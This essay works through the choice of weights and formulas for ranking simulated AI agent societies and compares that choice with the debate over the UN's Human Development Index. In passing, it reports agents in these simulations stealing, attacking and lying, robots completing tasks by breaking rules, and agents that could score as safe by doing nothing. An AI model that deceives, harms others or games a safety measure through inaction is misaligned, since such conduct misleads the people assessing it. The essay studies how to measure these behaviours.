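The ranking was the same under all 27 combinations of weights because each society's average results dominate those of the next. The evolved society has higher productivity than HHH and the same survival and conflict. HHH has higher productivity than Zero-Sum, more survivors and less conflict. No positive weights could have changed the order of these averages. Kumar and colleagues include a short proof about dominance in the paper's appendix but don't apply it to their own results.

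The test left out the LLM-generated rules, which are the only source of a real trade-off. Compared with HHH, they raise productivity by 0.21 and conflict by 0.09, while survival is the same. HHH therefore ranks higher only if

conflict weight × 0.09 > productivity weight × 0.21

which means that the conflict weight has to be more than 0.21 ÷ 0.09, or about 2.33, times the productivity weight. In the published formula it is 0.4 times as large, and the highest ratio in the tested range is 0.75. Including the fourth society would have produced another 27 agreements, so the omission did not hide a reversal.

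It did hide the threshold, which is the most useful result. The order changes when one attack or theft is as bad as losing 70 units of wood, nearly half of the shelter. Someone who thinks of the gridworld as a building site will find that exchange rate absurd, but someone who takes an attack to represent one company's agents sabotaging another's might accept it and so rank HHH above the LLM-generated rules.

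The weights also affect the size of the differences, even where they can't affect the order. The abstract reports that the evolved rules score 123% higher than HHH. Within the tested range, that lead would be 97% with weights of 0.4 for productivity and 0.4 for survival, and 150% with 0.6 and 0.2. The survival weight matters this much because both societies get the same bonus for the two agents that the Overseer leaves alive, and this bonus makes up 40% of HHH's score. An order that holds under every weighting is a solid finding, but the 123% figure is partly a product of the formula.

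The gridworld results of Niranjani and colleagues have the same structure. On average, the evolved rules had the highest productivity and the least conflict, and rules that agents wrote for themselves beat having no rules on both measures. No agents survived in any condition, so survival did not affect the ranking, and the weights could not have changed that order either.

A more informative test is to take each pair in which neither society dominates the other, calculate the exchange rate at which their order flips, and ask whether a sensible person could accept that rate. Almost every pair among the five worlds of *Emergence World* qualifies for this test. When survivors, crimes, posts and deceptions are put on min-max scales, Claude, Gemini, Mixed and GPT-5-mini can each come first or last depending on the weights, while Grok can come last but never first. Mixed, for example, comes last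 with weights of 0.4 on crimes and 0.6 on deceptions, even though it isn't last on any single measure.

Country and city rankings can be just as sensitive. Decancq and Lugo describe a 1987 analysis of quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas. Depending on the weights, 134 could rank first and 150 could rank last, and 59 of these could rank either first or last.

### Equal weights

Decancq and Lugo review eight methods for setting weights and find difficulties both with methods that derive weights from data and with those that start from value judgements. Data about how societies are can't establish what matters, and using value judgements requires somebody to decide whose judgements to use.

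Equal weighting is the most common choice. It is simple, leaves a ranker little room to favour a preferred candidate, and seems fair when there is no good reason to put one outcome above another. The objection is that equal weights also imply exchange rates that nobody has chosen. The economists Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire, whom Decancq and Lugo quote, call the method "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong".

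*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures whether robots, alone or in fleets, stay under control. It tests whether they use only the abilities they have permission to use, recover safely from faults, cope with software upgrades, obey human overrides and leave adequate records. The overall score combines 18 measures in four families, using one weight for each measure within its family and one for each family. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these 22 weights are "not empirically calibrated". By default, each family gets a quarter of the total weight, divided equally among its measures.

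Each family gets a quarter of the total weight, but individual measures are not weighted equally. Each of the three permission measures gets one twelfth of the total, while each of the six accountability measures gets one twenty-fourth. Splitting a measure in two, or moving it to another family, would change its weight even if no one had decided that it was more or less important.

Qin and colleagues deal with the problem by publishing the family scores next to the total and by testing three sets of weights. They ran four robot planners through 125 simulated household scenarios, and the planners kept the same order each time:

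| Planner | Permissions | Recovery | Upgrades | Accountability | Total | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With control layer | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.944 | 69.6% |
| SayCan-style | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.723 | 89.6% |
| Code-writing | 0.641 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.568 | 0.636 | 88.0% |
| Task success only | 0.593 | 0.998 | 0.325 | 0.392 | 0.577 | 89.6% |

The SayCan-style planner picks whichever proposed action looks most feasible, and the code-writing planner composes its actions as short programs. As in the gridworld, dominance explains much of the agreement between weightings. Both of these planners beat the last-ranked planner in every family, and the planner with the control layer is behind only on recovery, by at most 0.003. The only substantial trade-off is in the middle of the table, where the code-writing planner is better than the SayCan-style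 one on accountability but worse on permissions and upgrades. If the other three families share the remaining weight equally, accountability would need about 68% of the total to reverse their order. The ranking is therefore more robust than agreement across three sets of weights would show on its own.

The comparison in the last column is much closer. Qin and colleagues leave task completion out of the total because a robot can finish its task by breaking the rules, and they want to measure control separately. That is a good reason to publish a separate control score, but leaving task completion out gives it a weight of zero. If it were included, the planner with the control layer would rank first until task completion had about 52% of the weight, and the SayCan-style planner would lead beyond that point. For a buyer who cares about both control and task completion, that threshold is easier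 to use than a ranking that ignores task completion.

### The ranker's own judgement

Unequal weights can reflect what the index is for. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishery. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to a limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5, the fishery collapses. Shen and colleagues told agents that they liked, disliked, trusted or distrusted one another, and measured how well the groups preserved the fish.

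The overall score combines five measures. The number of months the fishery survives, the share of runs that last the full 12 months and the avoidance of overfishing each get a weight of 2/8. The total catch and the equality of catches each get 1/8. The stated reason is that the first three "directly assess system sustainability", which explains why they get more weight but not why they get exactly twice as much.

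Survival time and the share of runs that reach the end also overlap, so the weights alone don't show how much the final month counts. On a scale of 0 to 100, each extra month of survival normally adds about 2 points. But if every run lasts 12 months instead of 11, the score also gains the full 25 points for the share of runs that reach the end. This makes the twelfth month worth about 27 points, 13 times as much as any other. A fishery that would collapse in month 13 still gets all 25 points, because the simulation stops after month 12.

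Some findings hardly depend on the exact weights. Groups of three GPT-4.1 agents scored 81 to 82 points higher with fully positive relations than with fully negative ones. A difference that large is possible only if all three sustainability measures improved, whatever happened to the catches and their equality. By contrast, Qwen-3-32B agents scored 21 points lower when told to follow one another's suggestions than when told to resist them, and the uncertainty interval included zero. For a result of that size, the five measures are worth examining separately.

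### Weights from the data

Statistical methods are meant to set the weights without any judgement from the ranker. The best known is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of outcomes that captures the most variation among the societies. It is useful mainly because it shows which outcomes are correlated, which helps the ranker avoid double counting.

An outcome can vary a great deal without being valuable. Across the five worlds, the first principal component of standardised survivors, crimes, posts and deceptions captures 61% of the variation and increases with all four. Societies that stayed alive did more of everything, including stealing and lying, so using this component as an index would reward crime. Five worlds are too few for a serious analysis, but even with more, the method could not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

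Decancq and Lugo add that the weights are hard to explain to anyone who has to act on them and can change with each new edition of an index, which makes comparisons over time impossible. They quote the economist Andrea Brandolini's warning against "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task".

Some poverty researchers instead give more weight to rarer deprivations, on the theory that people feel worse about lacking what nearly everyone else has. Applied to agent societies, this rule would perversely give theft less weight if it became common in every society, even though it would then be a bigger problem.

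Another method, "benefit of the doubt", scores each society with whatever weights make it look best. Economists first used it to compare the performance of national economies. Its appeal is that unfavorable weights can't explain a low score. Without further limits, though, it is far too generous. Claude would be weighted on survival, Mixed on posts and GPT-5-mini on deception, and four of the five worlds would get a perfect score, including one in which everybody died. Grok would get about 0.78. Setting a minimum weight for each outcome makes the results more sensible, but then the ranker is choosing the weights again. Decancq and Lugo raise the deeper objection that a society may do well at something because it is easy, which doesn't make it valuable.

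The method is most useful for ruling societies out. If a society ranks poorly even under the weights most favorable to it, no other choice of weights would make it rank well.

### Asking experts or the public

Experts can judge how much each outcome matters when the data don't show it. In one common technique, each expert divides a budget of points among the outcomes. The builders of a European index of active citizenship asked 27 experts to do this and took the median of their answers. In a German exercise on indicators of air pollution, 400 experts from very different backgrounds gave very consistent answers. In another technique, experts compare every pair of outcomes, saying which matters more and by how much, and the weights are calculated from their answers.

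An obvious weakness of asking experts is that the weights depend on the mix of people the ranker invites. Security staff and product managers, for example, would probably disagree about how bad a theft between agents is. A less obvious weakness is the question they are asked. When Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers to rate the components of the Human Development Index from zero to ten, the average weights were not statistically different from the equal weights already in use. The researchers may really have favored equal weights, or they may have given the components similar ratings because they all sounded important.

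Asking experts which outcome is more important leaves out the size of the changes being compared. Conflict may matter more than productivity in general, but going from no thefts to one matters less than going from no building to a finished one. The ranker should instead ask the gridworld experts questions such as "How much wood would you give up to prevent one attack?" Their answers are exchange rates, which the ranker can convert into weights by arithmetic.

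Surveying the public is one way to address the objection that experts impose their own values. In the Maldives, people ranked the aspects of their standard of living in a household survey, and researchers turned the average ranking into weights. Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and use regression to estimate how much each aspect contributes. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that composite indices are easy to build but often contain trade-offs that are hard to see, while measures based on people's own preferences need much more data.

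For agent societies, the ranker must first decide whose preferences count. The people who own, use or live with the system are a better choice than the agents, whose answers would come from the same models that the index is supposed to compare. A version of the regression method could estimate these people's preferences. The ranker would show operators the records of many runs, ask for an overall rating of each, and estimate how much a death or a theft lowers the rating. The estimates would be unreliable if deaths and thefts usually occurred together, because the regression could not separate their effects.

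### Putting a price on harm

Many costs are already measured in money, so a ranker may be able to use existing prices instead of inventing weights. For human deaths, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million.

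Such a price is explicit, rests on evidence about people's choices, and lets a ranker compare very different harms. But what people pay to avoid a tiny risk is not the sum for which they would accept certain death, and it does not establish how much output would justify killing somebody. Decancq and Lugo report a similar objection from the economists James Foster and Amartya Sen, who consider prices "inappropriate for well-being comparisons". In a war simulation where deaths stand for human ones, a price per death would mean that a sufficiently valuable victory could outweigh any atrocity.

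Borrowing a number from government practice can also make that practice look more settled than it is. In *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, Feldscher (January 2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was dropping its longstanding practice of calculating the economic value of health benefits when setting limits on air pollution. A comparison that only adds up dollars gives zero weight to any benefit that has no dollar value.

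Leaving benefits out of a calculation can make a net cost look like a saving. Trump administration officials claimed that ending greenhouse gas rules for cars and trucks would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. According to McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, that figure includes none of the rules' benefits, and one of the EPA's own calculations suggests that removing the rules could cost billions.

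Britain also changed its methods in 2026. In February, HM Treasury thoroughly rewrote *The Green Book* (2013), the government's guidance on appraising policies and projects, and reframed value for money and the ratio of benefits to costs. In October, it changed its approach to discounting, which determines how much less a benefit counts if it arrives later. Anyone who takes a price from official guidance should therefore record the edition it came from and what the figure leaves out.

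When an agent's death is only an outage, human prices are irrelevant and the operator's own costs are a better source for the weights. Suppose that finishing both gridworld projects is worth $10,000, replacing a lost agent costs $500, and investigating and repairing each attack or theft costs $300. The full ranges of survival (six agents) and conflict (ten acts) are then worth $3,000 each. Dividing the values for productivity, survival and conflict by their $16,000 total gives weights of 0.625 for productivity and about 0.19 each for survival and conflict.

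These weights differ from the published ones, but anyone can see where they come from and challenge a price they disagree with. They can also show which price the choice depends on. Compared with HHH, the LLM-generated rules produce $2,100 more output and 0.9 more attacks or thefts per run, so they are the better choice unless an incident costs more than about $2,300. An operator whose own repair bill is $300 might still reach that figure after adding the losses of customers and other outsiders, which the company's accounts are likely to omit.

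## Deciding how far output can make up for harm

If an operator uses a weighted sum and prices every incident at $2,300, the fiftieth theft lowers a society's score by as much as the first. Adjusting the weights changes that price but can't make it rise as the harm gets worse. The ranker therefore decides how far output can make up for harm by choosing the formula, which is a separate choice from the weights.

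### The power mean

The usual tool is the power mean. It needs scores (x) for which higher is always better, so a harm has to enter as safety, and weights (w) that add up to 1:

Index = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each score to the power ρ (the Greek letter rho), takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ to return it to the original scale. The lower ρ is, the more the worst scores pull the index down. Four cases have names:

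- **Arithmetic mean (ρ = 1):** the ordinary weighted sum.
- **Geometric mean (ρ → 0):** at exactly 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as ρ gets close to 0 the result approaches x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × …, so the scores are multiplied instead of added.
- **Harmonic mean (ρ = −1):** 1 divided by the weighted average of 1/x.
- **Minimum (ρ → −∞):** the lowest score, whatever the others are.

Suppose society A has an output score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.2, society B scores 0.5 on both, and output and safety have equal weights.

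| Formula | ρ | A | B | Safety needed to match B at full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Halfway to geometric | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A leads on the arithmetic mean and B leads on all the others. The order flips near ρ = 0.6. The last column gives the lowest safety score at which a society with a perfect output score of 1.0 would still tie with B. With the arithmetic mean, even a society with a safety score of 0 can tie with B. With the geometric mean, a society with a safety score below 0.25 can't catch B, because its output score can't go above 1.

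A ranker could also put B ahead by keeping the weighted sum and raising the weight on safety to 0.6, but this favours safe societies even if they produce little. A third society, C, which is safe but idle, with an output of 0.2 and a safety score of 0.9, would then come first with 0.62, ahead of B with 0.50 and A with 0.48. The geometric mean with equal weights puts B first and leaves A and C tied at 0.42, because a lower ρ favours balanced societies.

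In a power mean, the substitutability term in Decancq and Lugo's rule for exchange rates is no longer always 1. For the output needed to offset a small loss of safety, it is

(output ÷ safety)^(1−ρ)

For society B, the exchange rate between output and safety is 1 whatever ρ is, because its two scores are equal. For society A, it is 4.5 with the geometric mean and about 20 with the harmonic mean. So the exchange rate under a power mean varies between societies, depending on how unequal each society's two scores are.

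Few people have an opinion about ρ itself, but they can answer a question such as "If a society had the same score on both outcomes, what would that score have to be for you to find it exactly as good as A?" An answer of 0.5 implies a ρ of about 0.6, and an answer of 0.42 implies the geometric mean.

### What a zero does

A geometric mean multiplies its components together, so a single zero makes the whole index zero. Survival was always zero in the 80-turn gridworld of Niranjani and colleagues, so a geometric mean would have given every group a zero, even the one that finished both projects peacefully.

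Min-max scaling makes this worse, because it gives the lowest-ranked society on each measure a zero even if its result is quite good. Scoring the five worlds of *Emergence World* this way on survivors, crimes, posts and deceptions gives every world except Mixed at least one zero. A geometric mean would therefore rank Mixed first with 0.47, despite its seven deaths, and give the other four 0. The plain average of the same scores puts Claude first with 0.67, Gemini second with 0.62 and Mixed third with 0.53.

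Replacing the zeros with a small positive number can make the ranking depend on which number is chosen, because a geometric mean is most sensitive near zero. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) criticises the UN's Gender Inequality Index for recording countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%, and asks why it was not 0.01% or 0.001%. Replacing Claude's zero for deception with 0.1 gives it an index of 0.51, ahead of Mixed, while 0.01 gives it 0.29, well behind.

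A better solution is to decide in advance what a score of zero should mean. *On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) argues that with a geometric mean, or any lower ρ, zero should mark a situation so catastrophic that performance on the other outcomes no longer matters. The death of every agent might be such a situation, but coming last out of five with 18 lies is not.

Suppose the crime score reaches zero at 1,000 crimes, the lie score reaches zero at 100 lies, and the scale for posts runs from 0 to 500. The geometric mean then gives Claude 0.80, Gemini 0.64 and Mixed 0.59. The two extinct worlds still score 0, but now by the ranker's choice. A ranker who finds this too harsh can set ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, a society with full output and no safety scores 0.25.

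### Subtracting a harm or rescaling it as safety

The Stability Score subtracts 0.2 × conflict. It could instead add 0.2 × (1 − conflict), which treats the absence of conflict as a good. In a weighted sum, this change raises every society's score by 0.2 and doesn't affect their ranking. No score can then be negative, so the floor at zero becomes unnecessary. But the change also shrinks the evolved rules' percentage lead over HHH from 123% to 68%, which is another reason not to rely on the original figure.

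A ranker who uses a geometric mean has to rescale the scores so that none is negative, and the point at which safety reaches zero then has a large effect on the result. Suppose a ranker keeps the Stability Score's weights and its maximum of ten attacks or thefts, but uses a geometric mean. A society with the output and survival of the evolved rules would score 0.69 with no attacks or thefts, 0.43 with nine and 0 with ten. The tenth would lower the score more than the first nine together. If safety reached zero at 40 attacks or thefts instead, a society with ten would score 0.65.

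The order of the steps also matters. If a ranker combines several harms with a geometric mean before converting the total into safety, the smallest harm gets the most weight. The GPT-5-mini world had ten deaths, two crimes and no lies, so its total harm would be zero, the same as in a society where nothing went wrong. To give the worst harm the most weight before the conversion, the ranker needs a ρ above 1.

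### How the Human Development Index changed its formula

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with fixed goalposts. Income enters as a logarithm, so an extra dollar counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one. Until 2010, the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores:

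HDI = (life + education + income) ÷ 3

Since the report of that year, it has been the geometric mean:

HDI = (life × education × income)^(1/3)

Critics had long objected that the old formula made the three components perfect substitutes, so a gain in one could always make up for a loss in another at the same rate. UNDP wanted the index to reflect how well rounded a country's performance was, and to reflect a change in any component. In the same edition, it also changed the measures of education and income, and the minimum and maximum values used to scale each component.

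Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of research, objected in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) that the change had given longer life too little value relative to income in poor countries. He warned that a poor country whose health system collapsed, shortening lives, could still raise its HDI with a little economic growth. He calculated the exchange rate between life and income, that is, the extra income per person that would keep a country's HDI the same if life expectancy fell by one year.

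Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) reports that the index valued a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, $5.51 in Liberia, the next lowest, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed by a factor of only 460. The index's switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

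The formulas show why. With the arithmetic mean and the goalposts of 2010, a year of life expectancy would have been worth about 10% of average income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. The geometric mean multiplies that value by

income score ÷ life score

Zimbabwe's income per person was $176, barely above the $163 at which the income score was zero, so its income score was only about 0.01. Its life score was about 0.42. Dividing the income score by the life score gives about 0.03, and multiplying $18 by that ratio gives roughly 50 cents. In most countries the income score was also lower than the life score, though by less, so the value of a year fell there too.

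As UNDP intended, the geometric mean gave priority to the component that was furthest behind, which in Zimbabwe was income.

Zimbabwe had the lowest HDI in the world, 0.14, and the Democratic Republic of Congo had the next lowest, 0.24. Ravallion calculated that if Zimbabwe's income and schooling stayed the same, it would need a life expectancy of 154 years to match the Democratic Republic of Congo's score. The index is the cube root of the product of the life expectancy, schooling and income scores, so raising it from 0.14 to 0.24 through life expectancy alone requires a life expectancy score about five times as high.

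Much of the problem came from the low goalpost for income, which is the income that scores zero. If it had been $100 instead of $163, the same formula would have valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at about $3.70, which is still very little but seven times as much as it gave with $163.

### The UN office's reply, and Ravallion's answer

The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi used Ravallion's figures to argue that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. Francisco Rodríguez, the head of research at the UN office that produces the index, replied in December 2010 that the effect on Africa's position was small. Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world's with the new formula and would have been 64.1% with the old one.

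His main argument was that the HDI measures capabilities, the conditions people have for pursuing lives they find meaningful, and not welfare. Its exchange rates are therefore not prices for human life. A little extra income greatly expands what very poor people can do but hardly changes what rich people can do. A year of life in a rich country therefore looks extremely valuable in dollars because each dollar there adds so little to people's capabilities.

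Rodríguez also defended imperfect substitutability. A country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should emphasize health more than it did before, but a formula with perfect substitutability gives health the same importance however bad people's health gets.

Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that this was inconsistent, because substitutability is entirely a matter of exchange rates. Someone who objects to the old index's constant rates can't also call it a mistake to calculate the new ones. He added that the logarithm of income did not explain everything, because the weight on life expectancy itself had fallen.

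Both men were partly right. The old formula would also have produced a gap between the richest and poorest countries, by a factor of about 460, because it too used the logarithm of income. The geometric mean accounts for the remaining factor of about 37. Ravallion was also right that the geometric mean reduced the weight on life. An extra year of life in Zimbabwe would have added about 0.0053 to the index with the arithmetic mean, but it added only 0.0018 with the geometric mean. This comparison doesn't depend on the value of a dollar.

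The argument about capabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Even if the HDI doesn't measure welfare, a government that wants to raise its HDI has the same incentive to accept a lower life expectancy in return for slightly higher incomes.

Ravallion proposed an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty rather than a return to perfect substitutes. The index applies a curved function to each component, such as the square root, and then averages the results. With square roots, it ranks countries exactly as a power mean with ρ = 0.5 would. In this kind of average, the amount an extra year of life adds to the index doesn't depend on income or schooling. Ravallion's version also dropped the logarithm of income, and Rodríguez complained that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for dropping it.

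The new formula also changed the value placed on education, though life and income got most of the attention. In the published version of his paper, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found that the formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

### Should a year of life count the same everywhere?

Anand's objection rests on an ethical principle, not on dollar values. He calls it the "universality of life claims", and it holds that an extra year of life should count the same for anyone, in any country. The old HDI satisfied this principle, since an extra year of life expectancy added the same amount to the index everywhere. In the new HDI, an extra year adds more in a country with higher income and more schooling. Anand thinks this goes against the whole idea of human development.

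Anand also shows that the geometric mean can hide a change, although UNDP's reasoning was that it would make every change noticeable. If a country scores 0.5 for life, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income, and its life score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4 but the geometric mean stays at 0. He recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, which also lets anyone work out how much of a country's score comes from each component.

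Marc Fleurbaey, another economist, defends the new formula by separating two questions. One is how much an extra year is worth to the people who live it. Most people would prefer to spend that year in good health and with enough money, so he thinks it reasonable that the year adds more to a country's score when living conditions there are better. The other is which country should get help first. Fleurbaey would give priority to the worst-off, so saving lives in Zimbabwe can matter more than saving lives in Italy, even if Zimbabwe's score would rise by less than Italy's.

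The second answer requires another formula that combines the scores of all countries and gives extra weight to low ones. UNDP publishes only the list of country scores. Fleurbaey thinks this leads readers to mistake the list for an assessment of the world.

Using the geometric mean of the countries' HDIs as the missing formula for the world's score would largely reconcile the two. Income and schooling would then no longer affect the value of a year of life, which would depend only on how far a country's life expectancy was above the minimum of 20. An extra year in the Zimbabwe of 2010 would count more than twice as much as one in a country where people live to 80. Anand would still object to that difference, because he wants a year to count the same at every level of life expectancy.

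People who rank agent societies face the same disagreement. Suppose two groups of ten agents each have five survivors, and the index is a geometric mean that weights survival and output equally. Saving a sixth agent adds 0.064 to the index if the group's output is 0.9, but only 0.021 if its output is 0.1. This is sensible when a death is only an outage, because a working agent is worth more in a group that gets things done. When simulated deaths stand for human ones, as in Drinkall's war game, Anand's principle is the better guide, because a civilian's death shouldn't count for less just because the army that caused it was also failing to reach its objectives.

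Fleurbaey's distinction is useful here too. A score for each society is enough for choosing one to deploy. Someone deciding which of several running societies to make safer also needs a rule for which one takes priority, and shouldn't simply spend money wherever it raises a score the most.

### Better exchange rates, worse rankings

Chakravarty's index avoids treating its components as perfect substitutes without putting such a low monetary value on life in poor countries. But Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that although Chakravarty's indices clearly had more sensible exchange rates than the HDI, the HDI ranked countries more sensibly.

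Two formulas can rank countries almost identically yet imply very different exchange rates. A ranking compares countries as they are, and the differences between them are often so large that many formulas give the same order. An exchange rate describes the effect of a small change in one country, and the table may contain no pair of countries that differ in that way. When the HDI switched from an additive to a multiplicative formula, the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe fell by about 97%, yet the two versions' rankings have a correlation above 0.99.

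Zambrano identified which assumptions cause the odd exchange rates and which cause the odd rankings, and showed how to build an index without either set. His approach is to ask the public what the exchange rates should be, which again raises the question of whose values should set the weights.

A ranker should therefore check both the order a formula produces at the top of the table and the exchange rates it implies, such as how much extra output would make up for one more death. Either can be plausible when the other is not.

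### The formula today

UNDP still uses the geometric mean. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the goalposts at 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and at $100 and $75,000 for income per person. UNDP uses the arithmetic mean only within the education score, which averages the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect. It considers perfect substitutability appropriate there because many developing countries have poorly educated adults but are eager to get all their children into school.

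UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, added a separate index of people's relationship with nature. The new figures for India suggest that the HDI formula is still the same geometric mean. Open Magazine's *What Does India’s New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) lists a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 7.3 years of schooling for adults, 13 expected years for children, an income of $10,332 and an HDI of 0.700. With the 2025 goalposts, these figures give a geometric mean of 0.699 and an arithmetic mean of 0.704. Rounding can explain why the geometric mean differs from the published HDI, but the arithmetic mean is too far off.

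Today's exchange rates are much less alarming for a country that isn't close to a goalpost. In UNDP's worked example, Benin has a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806. A year of life there is worth about $340 with the geometric mean, compared with about $390 with the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean therefore lowers the value by only 12% in Benin, whereas it lowered it by 97% in Zimbabwe in 2010.

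At the other end of the scale, nine countries had incomes above $75,000 in 2023. Extra income no longer raises their scores, so no amount of it can make up for a lost year of life.

### Exchange rates for agent societies

A ranker who wants to protect agents' lives might choose a geometric mean, which sometimes helps. With the earlier weights of 0.2 for survivors and 0.8 for posts, the weighted sum ranked the Mixed world first. With the same weights and scales, the geometric mean ranks Gemini first with 0.82 and Mixed second with 0.79.

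The change comes from the exchange rate between agents and posts. In the weighted sum, one agent was worth nine posts in every world. With the geometric mean, the Mixed world would need 38 more posts to make up for losing one of its three survivors, while the Gemini world would need fewer than eight to make up for losing one of its ten, and the Claude world fewer than seven. The new formula therefore gives an agent's life more weight where most agents are already dead and less where everyone is alive.

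In a society that produces very little, the value of a life can fall almost to zero. The next table shows how much output would have to rise to make up for one more death in a group of ten agents when output and survival have equal weight.

| Society | Arithmetic | Geometric | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 0.90, three alive | 0.10 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Output 0.50, five alive | 0.10 | 0.125 | Impossible |
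| Output 0.05, nine alive | 0.10 | 0.006 | No increase needed |

The third society is in the same position as Zimbabwe. Most of its agents are alive but its output is close to zero, so a tiny gain in output makes up for a death. Even under the minimum, which allows the least substitution of all, the society could lose eight of its nine remaining agents without changing its score, because output would still be the lower of the two numbers.

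The peaceful but unproductive HHH society in the gridworld has a similar problem. The LLM-generated rules score 18% higher than HHH under a weighted sum that counts safety as a good, and 28% higher under a geometric mean of the same average results, even though the society using them has more attacks and thefts. The gap widens because the geometric mean penalizes a low outcome more heavily, and HHH's lowest outcome is output.

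A ranker who uses anything other than a weighted sum should therefore calculate the exchange rates for each society at its actual results, starting with the societies where output is lowest. If too small a gain in output would make up for a death there, the ranker can raise ρ, give survival more weight, or set a limit on deaths instead of relying on an average to protect life.

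## Setting limits on harm before output counts

Under any average except the minimum, enough output can make up for a death in at least some societies. Anyone who thinks some harms should decide a society's rank regardless of its output needs a different kind of rule.

### A limit, a priority order and a veto

With a *harm limit*, the ranker removes every society above a chosen level of harm and ranks the rest on output. Harm below the limit doesn't affect the ranking. If the limit is 100 crimes, the ranker compares a society with 99 crimes and one with none on output alone.

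In a *strict priority order*, the ranker compares societies on the most important harm first and uses output only to break exact ties. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever the other letters are.

A *veto* is part of ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s. ELECTRE compares societies two at a time. Society A outranks society B, meaning that A is judged at least as good as B overall, if the outcomes on which A is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, say 60%, and B doesn't beat A on any single outcome by more than the veto threshold, a margin set by the ranker. A veto blocks the conclusion that A outranks B but doesn't disqualify A. If B doesn't outrank A either, the two are incomparable.

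The next table applies these rules to the five worlds of *Emergence World*. The veto example gives survivors, crimes and posts equal weight and sets the thresholds at five survivors and 300 crimes.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At most two crimes, then posts | Claude, GPT-5-mini; the others are out |
| At most five deaths, then posts | Gemini, Claude; the others are out |
| Both limits, then posts | Claude; the others are out |
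| Fewest crimes, then posts | Claude, GPT-5-mini, Grok, Mixed, Gemini |
| Fewest deaths, then crimes, then posts | Claude, Gemini, Mixed, GPT-5-mini, Grok |
| Veto | Claude above all the others; Gemini incomparable with the other three |

Claude ranks first under every rule except the limit on deaths alone. Under that rule Gemini ranks first, because its 683 crimes don't count and it had 32 more posts than Claude. The veto most affects the order of Gemini and Mixed. Mixed had fewer crimes and more posts, and those two measures make up two thirds of the weight, so it would outrank Gemini if the Gemini world hadn't had seven more survivors.

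Ranking by conflict first reverses part of the Stability Score's order in the gridworld of Kumar and colleagues. The evolved rules still lead, but HHH moves above the LLM-generated rules despite scoring 21 points lower on productivity. Its agents never attacked or stole, while agents under the LLM-generated rules did so 0.9 times per run. A limit of one incident per run on average would admit both societies and put the LLM-generated rules back ahead.

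### Harm from doing nothing

Under the limit of two crimes, the GPT-5-mini world ranks second even though all its agents died, while the Gemini world, whose agents all survived, is disqualified. The GPT-5-mini agents died through neglect, which a limit on forbidden acts can't measure.

The same gap shows up in office work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 555 tasks in simulated business software. Of these, 165 forbid some action or protect some record. In 2,640 attempts at those 165 tasks, agents avoided everything forbidden 91.2% of the time. Most of their failures came from leaving required steps undone. To catch harm by omission, a ranker therefore has to list duties as well as prohibitions, or set a limit on the result of neglect, such as deaths.

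An agent can also lower its measured rate of harm by doing nothing. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, had eight models set wages and prices, trade, and advise clients, and measured the share of their actions that broke a rule. The rates ranged from 8.5% to 40.6%. They excluded cases with no action from this rate and reported them separately, because otherwise an agent that never acted would get a perfect safety score.

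### No starvation allowed

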